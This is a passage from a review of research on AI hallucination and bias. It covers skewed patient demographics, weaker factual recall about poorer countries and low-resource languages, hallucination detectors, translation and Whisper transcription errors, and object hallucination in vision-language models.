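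Models write about too many Black patients, which frequency alone cannot explain if white people dominate the corpus. A more likely reason is that medical texts mention race mostly when a disease is more common in a minority, which makes the association stronger than the actual difference in prevalence. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included which groups a disease was "more prevalent in" but no figures.

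Another cause may be that a model generates the most typical patient each time. If 60% of patients with a condition are women, every patient it generates would then be a woman. Consistent with this, Docking and colleagues found that the models exaggerated whichever sex was in the majority. But *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 90% of GPT-4's heart failure patients were men. The real share is about half, so exaggerating a majority cannot explain that result.

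Instructions do not reliably fix the problem. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) told five models to follow US disease statistics and avoid stereotypes, but all five still deviated significantly from the statistics for all ten diseases tested. Models can also miss real differences. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, a 2026 audit of simulated mental health patients, found that none of four models reproduced the racial gaps in the US population.

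These associations can determine a diagnosis when the model has no other evidence. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked models to diagnose a chest X-ray without attaching one. When the user claimed to be a 32-year-old Black man or woman, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies. For a white man of the same age, its most common answer was a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 4.7 named sarcoidosis in 43% of replies to the young Black man and 13% to the young Black woman, and declined to diagnose anyone else.

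Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, and Vohra notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a skewed corpus from that of accurate knowledge of prevalence. Such knowledge could explain why the model named the disease more often for Black patients, but hardly why it did so three times in four, since sarcoidosis is uncommon in every group.

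## Do models invent more about poorer countries and in languages with little text?

Language models get more questions wrong about poor countries than about rich ones, and most models also do worse in languages with little text online. These effects can have different causes. A model with no information about Nigeria's birth rate will fail in any language, while one that has learned the figure may give it in English but get it wrong in Yoruba, a Nigerian language.

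Most tests mark a refusal as wrong, so more wrong answers do not always mean more inventions. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026), an exploratory test of Llama-3 8B, only 11.4% of the model's replies contained a factual answer. The model refused far more often than it answered, especially on questions about the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Such a model would score worse on questions about these countries even if it invented nothing.

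### Events in rich and poor countries

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on notable events in 22 countries. The events came from Wikipedia pages that each list one country's main events in one year. DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions and answers from the news articles and other sources those pages cite. Including questions about events of worldwide importance, there were 17,370 questions in English, covering 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 also marked the models' answers, and on a sample of 200 its marks agreed with a person's 88.5% of the time.

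For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The gap reached 41 points in the worst cases, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some events were too recent for the models' training data, but the largest gap was still 40 points when only events before 2023 were counted.

For these older events, average accuracy for a country had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its gross domestic product (GDP), but only 0.15 with its population. GDP here is the size of the whole economy, not income per person. In the 2015 figures that Almeida and colleagues used, India's economy was larger than Canada's, although Indians were much poorer on average. The Human Development Index, which combines income per person with schooling and life expectancy, had a weaker correlation with accuracy, at 0.55. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a disadvantage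 for countries with small economies than for countries where people are poor.

Training data could explain this pattern. Faisal and colleagues found that a country's GDP was a better predictor than its population of how often datasets mentioned it. But Almeida and colleagues did not count how often any corpus mentioned these countries or events, so GDP is only a stand-in for coverage.

The questions also differ from country to country. Wikipedia's pages listed 4,466 British events and only 65 in Papua New Guinea. Those 65 events, spread over ten years, are probably mainly important ones, while a list of thousands has room for minor ones. This should make the British questions harder, which may hide part of the gap. But British questions could also be easier in ways nobody measured, for instance if more of their answers can be guessed. The figures for single countries are also rough. The Democratic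 Republic of Congo, for example, had only 31 English questions about events before 2023.

### The same questions about three countries

Asking identical questions about each country removes much of this uncertainty. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were about official population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. Native speakers wrote the questions in four Nigerian languages and translated them into English. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

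| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The country in a question affects accuracy more than the language does, but the language effect is not far behind. Asking about Nigeria instead of Britain reduces the number of correct answers by 59%, in both English and Yoruba. Asking in Yoruba instead of English reduces it by 44%, for both countries. Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that the country matters more, but they base this on differences in points, which give a less clear picture than proportions. They compare a 29-point drop from Britain to Nigeria in English with a 9-point drop from English to Yoruba on Nigeria, but the same change of language lowers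 accuracy on Britain by 22 points.

Models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about Britain and the United States almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 got about two thirds fewer right in the Nigerian languages. But even the best models of 2026 did much worse on questions about Nigeria. The three strongest got 66% to 79% right on Britain and the United States in English, but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria.

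The researchers also let the models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages. Average accuracy changed by less than two points, so writing the answers in those languages was not the main problem. Trouble understanding the questions may still have been part of it. Accuracy fell least in Nigerian Pidgin, presumably because it shares so much vocabulary with English, even though it has the smallest Wikipedia of the four languages.

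The same question can be harder to answer about one country than another. A single survey from 2024 supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and its final report appeared only in 2025, possibly too late for some models' training data. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census. Some British and American answers may also be easier to guess. Eight or nine in each set come from a database on water and sanitation, and a guess close to 100% will often be right for a rich country. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

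The researchers also did not separate invented figures from refusals. They told the models to reply with only the answer, which left little room for "I don't know", so many of the wrong answers were probably made-up numbers.

### Famous facts and obscure ones

The kind of fact matters as much as the country. Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 97.7% of the questions on politics and 95.8% of those on culture, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. Capitals and presidents appear in many documents, while a mortality rate may appear in one table of a long report. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn little from such tables because training corpora consist mostly of prose, but they did not test this. Models also struggle with numbers outside Africa. In earlier research on US counties, which Afolabi and colleagues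 cite, models correctly answered 56.8% of narrative questions and less than 15.5% of numerical ones.

For famous subjects, the difference between regions can be small. In an older study, *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for biographies of the people who led various countries in 2015. They split each biography into short claims and used software to check the claims against English Wikipedia. When GPT-4 wrote in English, Wikipedia supported 60.7% of the claims about African leaders, 60.7% about European leaders, 61.3% about Asian leaders and 63.2% about leaders in the Americas.

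Shafayat and colleagues see a Western bias in their results, partly because leaders from Europe and the Americas dominated the 20 most accurate biographies in most languages. The bias in the English averages is tiny. A head of state is well documented even in a small country, so these biographies may be a poor guide to how models describe a local mayor or a village school.

Models mostly do worse on poorer places in other tests too. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had more trouble with the geography of Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than with New York's, and *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that they check statements from the Global North more accurately. In *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists of facts, models did worst on Africa and Asia, but they did as well on South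 America as on much richer regions, so wealth doesn't fully explain the differences.

The main exception is *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tested knowledge of time and place. Llama3-70B did best on questions involving African countries and significantly worse on those involving North America. One likely reason is that most African countries have a single time zone and never change their clocks, while the United States and Canada have several zones and mostly use daylight saving time. Simpler facts can be easier to get right even if they appear less often in the training data.

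### Dull advice and sad stories

A model can also treat poor countries differently without stating anything false. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) collected about 100,000 travel recommendations and 200,000 stories from five models, for places worldwide. They measured how distinctive the vocabulary was for each place and how many locations the text named, and used GPT-4 to identify the emotions in the stories.

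Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was about 40% less distinctive than advice for North America. Stories set in North America named about twice as many locations as stories set in sub-Saharan Africa. Hardship featured in 47% of the sub-Saharan African stories and 20% of the North American ones.

None of this is hallucination in itself. A story is fiction, and travel advice that names few places can be accurate. Naming fewer places also gives a model fewer chances to make one up. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check the advice by measuring how far the named places were from the town in question, but could not do so reliably because many places share a name and some, like the Himalayas, cover a huge area. For places in poor countries, GPT-4 was more likely to respond that it was unfamiliar with the place or that the place was not known for tourism, which was the right response if it lacked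 the information.

In the study, the distinctiveness of GPT-4's travel advice had a correlation of 0.47 with how often the Pile mentioned the country, and 0.39 with GDP per person. Hardship in GPT-4's stories had a correlation of only −0.20 with mentions, but −0.54 with GDP per person. Thin coverage in training data might therefore explain why some advice is generic, but it hardly explains why stories about poorer countries are sad. The content of the coverage is a more plausible reason, since much of what people write about poor countries concerns poverty, war and disease. Actual hardship must also account for part of the difference, and the study cannot show how much is exaggeration.

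### The same fact in another language

A model can recall a fact in English but fail to recall it in Hindi. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters the same questions in five languages. The largest model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

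On questions about capitals, the four models averaged 77% accuracy in English, about 64% in German, 32% in Hindi, 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. The marking slightly exaggerates the drop because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer. An alternative spelling of an American town in Bengali script, for example, would count as wrong. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found the marking correct in more than 88% of cases outside English, so spelling cannot explain most of the drop.

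Almeida and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they translated their questions about events into each country's own language. For 10 of the 16 countries where English is not the main language, average accuracy changed by less than three points. Accuracy fell sharply only for Amharic in Ethiopia and Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea. They mostly tested larger models than Datta and colleagues did, and languages such as French, Russian and Indonesian have plenty of text online.

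Qwen2-72B lost more accuracy outside English than any other model, largely because it declined to answer more often. Some other models rarely refuse. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, GPT-4o explicitly refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across nine languages. When such models fail in a low-resource language, they nearly always give some kind of answer.

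### Answering from a supplied text

Models make more errors in smaller languages even when they are given a text that contains the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia articles and asked questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, so the models needed no outside knowledge. A classifier marked every token (a word or piece of a word) in the models' answers that the article did not support. The table gives the share of answers with at least one such token.

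| Model | Parameters | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen | 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama | 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The larger models did far better than the smallest one, but every model hallucinated at least six times as often in Icelandic as in English. Icelandic has more web pages per speaker than English but far fewer in total. A model learns from the total, so we would expect this result if the amount of text matters.

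Thoresen and Smart warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. They report that it is about 90% accurate in both Danish and German, so its errors can hardly explain why the smallest model did three times worse in Danish than in German. They don't report its accuracy in Icelandic. Models also tend to break words in small languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag an error.

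Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, provide weaker evidence for the same pattern. They had six models reply to everyday conversations translated from English, and report few hallucinations in Mandarin but many in Hindi and Farsi. They call all three languages low-resource, yet attribute the good results in Mandarin to its abundant training data. Mandarin does not fit the label, since simplified Chinese alone makes up about 5% of pages in Common Crawl.

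Their measurements are also inconsistent. One automatic score for factual consistency was about 90% or higher in all three languages. On another score, which measures whether a reply follows from the reference, GPT-4o got 29% in Hindi, 20% in Farsi and 89% in Mandarin on one set of conversations. On the other set, GPT-3.5 scored lower in Mandarin than in Hindi. Many of the examples are off-topic replies rather than false statements. GPT-3.5, for instance, said it would be happy to help answer the question when asked in Hindi how old its children were.

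### Errors per word

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), the largest comparison of languages, found no link between hallucination and the amount of text in a language. It tested 11 models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions that were answered by articles from each language's own Wikipedia. The models answered at length from memory, and a detector compared their answers with the articles and flagged hallucinated tokens.

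Because the detector makes errors, the researchers corrected its count:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If it flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens with a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%, about 600 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Those 600 are half of all the hallucinated tokens, so the true total is about 1,200, or 12% of the 10,000.

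Across the 30 languages, the hallucination rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. Average rates for the models ranged from 7% to 12%.

Answer length explains part of the disagreement with other studies. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better. If 10% of the words are wrong in both English and Sindhi, a 300-word English answer contains 30 wrong words and a 100-word Sindhi answer contains 10. Counting errors per answer would then make English look worse.

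Thoresen and Smart also counted errors per token, but for Qwen3-14B the rate rose from 1% in English to 17% in Icelandic. Answer length therefore cannot explain the apparent conflict between the two studies, but they tested different abilities. Thoresen and Smart asked for a specific answer from a text. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues let the models choose what to say, and did not measure how much of the relevant information the answers covered. A model that is weak in a language might write a few safe generalities, which would keep its error rate low but give the user little information.

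GPT-4's biographies of national leaders show something similar. Those in Bengali were almost as accurate as those in English, at 58% against 61%, but contained far fewer facts. Its Swahili biographies were slightly more accurate than its English ones, while Chinese and Korean came last at 49%, even though Chinese has vastly more text online than Swahili. These scores can change quickly between models, and GPT-3.5 had scored only 12% in Bengali. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) also used biographies, in 19 languages, but did find differences between high- and low-resource languages in the Llama, Qwen and Aya models.

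The source texts are another possible reason for the conflict. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew each language's questions from that language's Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew questions covered different subjects. They also used only fairly long articles with a certain amount of collaborative editing. In a small Wikipedia, such articles may mostly cover well-known subjects, about which models make fewer errors in any language.

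The correction for detector errors is also least certain for languages with little text. People marked hallucinations in only five languages, all with plenty of text. For the other 25, the researchers estimated the detector's precision and recall on answers in which GPT-4 had planted errors. The two methods gave similar rates in the five languages, with a correlation of 0.83. But planted errors are easier to detect. In German, the detector scored 89.5 out of 100 on planted errors and 65.0 on those that people had marked. If this difference is greater in Sindhi, the true rate there could be well above 5.8%.

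It is well established that many models answer fewer questions correctly in low-resource languages, but it is still unclear whether a larger share of what they write in those languages is false.

### Whether detectors work in every language

If hallucination detectors fail in low-resource languages, they could make hallucination rates appear to differ between languages or hide a real difference. Datta and colleagues tested three detectors for this failure. One is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity while it answers. The other two involve putting the same question to the model several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign of hallucination.

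Datta and colleagues scored each method by how often it would rank a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. On questions about capitals, the classifier averaged 79 in English and about 70 to 75 in the other four languages, a small decline compared with the fall in the models' own accuracy. They suggest that detection declines less because it is a choice between two options, while answering requires the right sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of many thousands. The difference between the two declines was smaller on academic multiple-choice questions. In the humanities, accuracy in Bengali was 36% lower than in English, and the detector's score was 22% lower.

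The classifier needed examples in the language it was checking. A version trained on English alone had an average score on capitals of 80 in English but about 62 in German and 52 in Urdu, which is barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together removed most of this loss.

Other studies find that detection does get worse in languages with less text. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that also uses a model's internal activity did almost as well in French as in English but did worst in Amharic. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), models were best at spotting hallucinations in English text and worst in Hindi. Amharic has far less text than any language Datta and colleagues tested, which may explain why they saw a smaller decline.

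These results are only partly reassuring about the rates for Icelandic and Sindhi. The detectors behind those rates learned from examples in each language, but software had generated or translated the examples. These detectors also compare an answer with an article instead of reading the model's internal activity, so they may fail in different ways. Fluent speakers would have to mark a sample of real answers in each language to establish how accurate the detectors are.

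## Why do translation and transcription systems produce sentences that nobody wrote or said?

Translation and transcription systems sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the text or recording. Missing facts should matter little in these tasks, because the input contains nearly everything the system needs.

Dedicated translation and transcription systems usually have two parts. An encoder turns the source text or audio into numbers, and a decoder writes the output one token at a time. The probability of an output y₁ … yₙ for a source x is

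p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The decoder gives each possible next word a probability based on the source and the words already written. A clear, familiar source largely determines every word. If the source resembles little in the training corpus, it provides little useful information, so the decoder relies mostly on the preceding words, much like a language model continuing its own text. It then favours sentences that were common in training, and the opening words of a stock phrase make the rest of the phrase more likely.

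### Prophecies from nonsense

In 2018, Reddit users noticed that Google Translate was turning gibberish in less common languages into "bizarre-sounding prophecies" (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*). When the technology site Motherboard typed "dog" 19 times and translated it from Maori into English, the result mentioned the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Repeating "ag" in Somali produced references to cubits and the sons of Gershon.

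Alexander Rush, a Harvard researcher, told Motherboard that the likely cause was Google's move to neural machine translation a few years earlier. Such a system learns to produce text that looks like human language for any input, so very unfamiliar input can produce a fluent but unrelated sentence. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have little translated text, so Google might have trained on the Bible, which exists in many languages.

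Several of the Somali results resemble particular Old Testament verses. The Bible can't be the source of the reference to the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, but more recent religious writing could be. A Google spokesperson declined to tell Motherboard whether the training data included religious texts. The following year, in the introduction to the interview *Google’s head of translation on fighting bias in language*, Vincent (2019) attributed the prophecies to the system falling back on its data. That explanation supports Colbath's suggestion, but nobody outside Google can check how much of the Maori or Somali data was religious.

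### Translations detached from their source

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied M2M-100, a family of translation models trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web. They used the models to translate Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, and they could also examine training data.

They looked for two kinds of hallucination. To find translations detached from the source, they estimated how much the source contributed to each predicted word, compared with the words already written. They flagged translations whose source contribution fell below a threshold that only 0.02% of translations between well-resourced languages fell below, then unflagged any that other measures rated as good. To find meaningless repetition, they counted how often the most repeated four-word sequence appeared in the translation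 and in the source, and flagged the translation if its count was higher by at least two.

The table gives the share of translations that were hallucinations. The median is the middle rate across language directions, with English to Tamil and Tamil to English counted separately.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Mid-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
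| M2M small | 0.4 billion | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Hallucination was far more common in low-resource languages. Their average rates were much higher than their medians because a few translation directions failed very often. Hallucination was also more common when translating out of English than into it, at 4.1% against 2.3% for the medium model. Medical texts about COVID-19 did not consistently produce more hallucinations than Wikipedia text, perhaps because such a large training corpus already covers medicine.

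The content of the hallucinations is better evidence about their origin than the rates are. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained offensive language. More than one model produced the same offensive phrases when translating unrelated sentences, so the source sentences cannot explain them. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the Common Crawl data used for training and found translations that matched these phrases exactly.

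They also tried replacing each hallucination with another model's translation. Other models in the same family, which had mostly trained on the same data, were worse at correcting detached hallucinations than repetitive ones. Models from outside the family improved the translations much more. This again suggests that detached hallucinations come largely from the training data.

SMaLL100 is a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model, using the same number of sentences for every pair of languages. It hallucinated about a fifth as often as the large model in low-resource languages. Balanced data may have helped, but SMaLL100 also has a much simpler decoder, which probably makes it rely more on the source, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Fewer hallucinations also didn't necessarily mean better translations.

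Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, had already examined whether low reliance on the source predicts offensive output. They translated 472,991 English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages and checked the translations for words on lists of offensive terms. None of the English sentences contained such words, but 0% to 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The sentences covered 13 topics, and those containing nonsense words had the highest rate, 3.0%, which fits what happened with Google Translate.

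Source contribution alone was a weak predictor of offensive language. Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a word as a likely hallucination if the source contributed less than 40% to it. Among words describing a person, about 54% of the offensive ones were below that threshold, compared with 46% of the rest. Low contribution was more informative when the translation was also unstable, meaning that the word for "disabled" changed when, for example, "parent" was replaced with "grandparent". Translations with both features were offensive about twice as often as usual. Much of the remaining offensive language was ordinary mistranslation, as when "gangly" became a Catalan insult.

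### When chatbots translate

A language model that translates on request usually has no separate encoder, but it still predicts each word from the source text and the words already written. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Tianjin University found that leading language models almost never hallucinated on older translation tests, so the team built a harder test from translations that had failed.

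Four leading models each translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 widely used languages. Three other models checked the 16 million results for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed the cases that at least two of the three had flagged. They confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 translations. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts of under 50 characters, which give a model little context.

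Wu and colleagues then asked 17 models to translate the sentences that had produced those 5,435 failures. The share of hallucinated translations ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance. These figures are useful for comparing models but greatly overstate how often a user would see a hallucination, because the test included only sentences that a leading model had already failed on.

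Many of the errors are also hallucinations only in a loose sense. In about two thirds of the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed to the test, the model wrote in the wrong language, often a related one, such as Spanish for Portuguese or Chinese for Japanese. Such a translation can still be accurate. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, more often added information. One translation into Chinese turned "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into a statement that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. A skew in the training data could plausibly explain this, since Chinese text about buying gadgets presumably mentions Tmall often, but Wu and colleagues did not examine any model's training data. All 11 languages also have plenty of text, so the test does not measure hallucination in low-resource languages.

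In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe hallucination as a critical obstacle for machine translation. They published 350,959 translation samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated parts. These annotations should make automatic detectors easier to test.

### Words over silence

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, has the same two-part design as a dedicated translation system. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio, and it is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of one version.

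For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings of American English through Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the person had spoken, then checked those by hand.

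They found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invented text that was the same both times. In one case, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence that ended with a "blood-soaked stroller".

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Some contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, and others made-up names, relationships or illnesses. A smaller number imitated a video presenter or gave a web address. Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. The difference remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education.

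By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the system hallucinated on only 12 of the 187 recordings. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI did not hallucinate on any of the same recordings. The comparison favors these systems because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed, and the other systems might fail on different ones.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper on 301,317 clips of noises, animals, machinery and silence. The clips contained no speech, so any words in the transcripts had to be hallucinated. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from subtitled videos. Barański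 and colleagues conclude that Whisper learned these phrases from video transcripts.

The sound had little influence on the text. When the researchers cut or extended 200 sounds to different lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. The same sound often gave different text at different lengths. In another experiment, they added either silence or noise to real speech. Phrases from their list of typical hallucinations accounted for 68% of the hallucinations with added silence but 22% of those with added noise. We would expect this if the prior has more influence on the output when the input contains less information.

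### Are long pauses or training data to blame?

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses explained the higher hallucination rate for people with aphasia. Recordings of these speakers had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for other speakers. But within the aphasia group, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly more silence than those without (42.4% against 40.6%).

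The researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of silence and aphasia. They estimated that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Having aphasia raises the odds by about 44% when silence and word count are the same, but this estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. Pauses therefore probably explain part of the difference. Whisper's training data may also have included little aphasic speech, but the researchers did not test this.

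A pause can trigger a hallucination, but Whisper must have learned in training to write words over it. Its corpus may have contained too few silent recordings with empty transcripts. It may also have contained false transcripts. Subtitle files often put a credit or a message of thanks over closing music, so a corpus of subtitled videos would pair audio without speech with words that nobody says. A shortage of silent recordings could explain why Whisper writes something, but false transcripts better explain why it so often writes "thanks for watching". Zolkepli combined public lists of Whisper's hallucinations in 100 languages, and they include the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". OpenAI has not published Whisper's corpus, so nobody outside the company can search it for these phrases.

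Changing the training data is a more direct test. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) trained Whisper further on a mixture in which 1% of the samples were noise with an empty transcript. The new model produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. But Wagner and colleagues also changed how the model splits text into tokens and trained it to transcribe every hesitation, so the noise samples may not account for all of the improvement.

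Zolkepli ran a more controlled experiment, using each of 33 training set-ups twice on the same version of Whisper, once with each of two data mixtures. The first mixture was mostly audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. The second added 22,845 clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate. The table shows one typical pair and the pair that includes Zolkepli's preferred model.

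| Version of Whisper | Wrote words over audio without speech | Recovered phrases that were spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Typical pair, without spoken phrases | 94.8% | 60.2% |
| Typical pair, with spoken phrases | 61.9% | 79.9% |
| Preferred pair, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Preferred pair, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

Adding the spoken phrases reduced hallucination in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. Silent examples alone tended to make the model leave out real speech. An existing Malay version of Whisper, trained on audio without speech, had the same problem. It rarely wrote words over noise, but it recovered only 41% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68% for the model it was built from.

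The experiment shows that training data strongly affect this kind of hallucination. However, the original model's 99.9% is so high because Zolkepli searched for clips on which Whisper failed. Adding the spoken phrases also reduced the share of clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%, so the balance of the mixture may matter as much as the phrases. On ordinary speech, the preferred model's average character error rate across 58 languages was 0.40, up from the original's 0.31.

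Filtering the audio or the transcript can also reduce hallucinations without retraining. Barański and colleagues found that removing stretches without speech before transcription cut the rate of detected hallucinations from 21% to 0.2% in a test that mixed speech with noise. Deleting repetitions and commonly hallucinated phrases from the transcript also helped, but people do say some of those phrases, such as "thank you", so a filter cannot safely delete them all.

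Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, changed the decoder's internal activity instead. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and normally discards the transcript if that probability is above 60%. The researchers compared the decoder's activity on sounds that triggered hallucinations with its activity on sounds that Whisper correctly rejected. They identified the main differences and subtracted the corresponding part of the activity during transcription, which raised the estimated probability of no speech.

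Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, this lowered the average hallucination rate from 31.3% to 2.4%. A version that makes the change only when Whisper already assigns some probability to the absence of speech lowered it to 3.7%. Neither version retrains the model, so Whisper must already have much of the information it needs to recognise audio without speech. Missing training examples are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

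The gentler version also discarded between 0.4% and 10% of recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud, depending on the model and the test. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not test people with aphasia, whose long pauses might make Whisper discard more of what they say.

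## Why do vision-language models report objects that are not in the picture?

A vision-language model may mention a cup when it describes a photograph of an empty dining table. The photograph contains plenty of information, unlike the silent recordings for which Whisper produces words. Tables and cups appear together in many pictures and captions, so a model could learn to expect one with the other. Experiments suggest that such pairings cause some of these errors. They also show that models often fail to use visual information they have.

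### How a picture reaches the language model

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design of a vision-language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A projection layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the words of the question, layer by layer, and an output layer then assigns a probability to every possible next token.

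The language model has learned from text to give "cup" a fairly high probability after "On the table there is a". If the picture has no cup, the vectors from the picture have to lower that probability enough for another word to become more likely.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measured this pull by having models complete sentences about pictures. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, a model may well choose volleyball. The researchers define the strength of the prior as

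P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(right answer)]

where the model computes both probabilities without the picture. If it gives volleyball 60% and soccer 5%, the strength is 0.92. In all five models tested, a stronger prior went with more wrong answers once the model had the picture.

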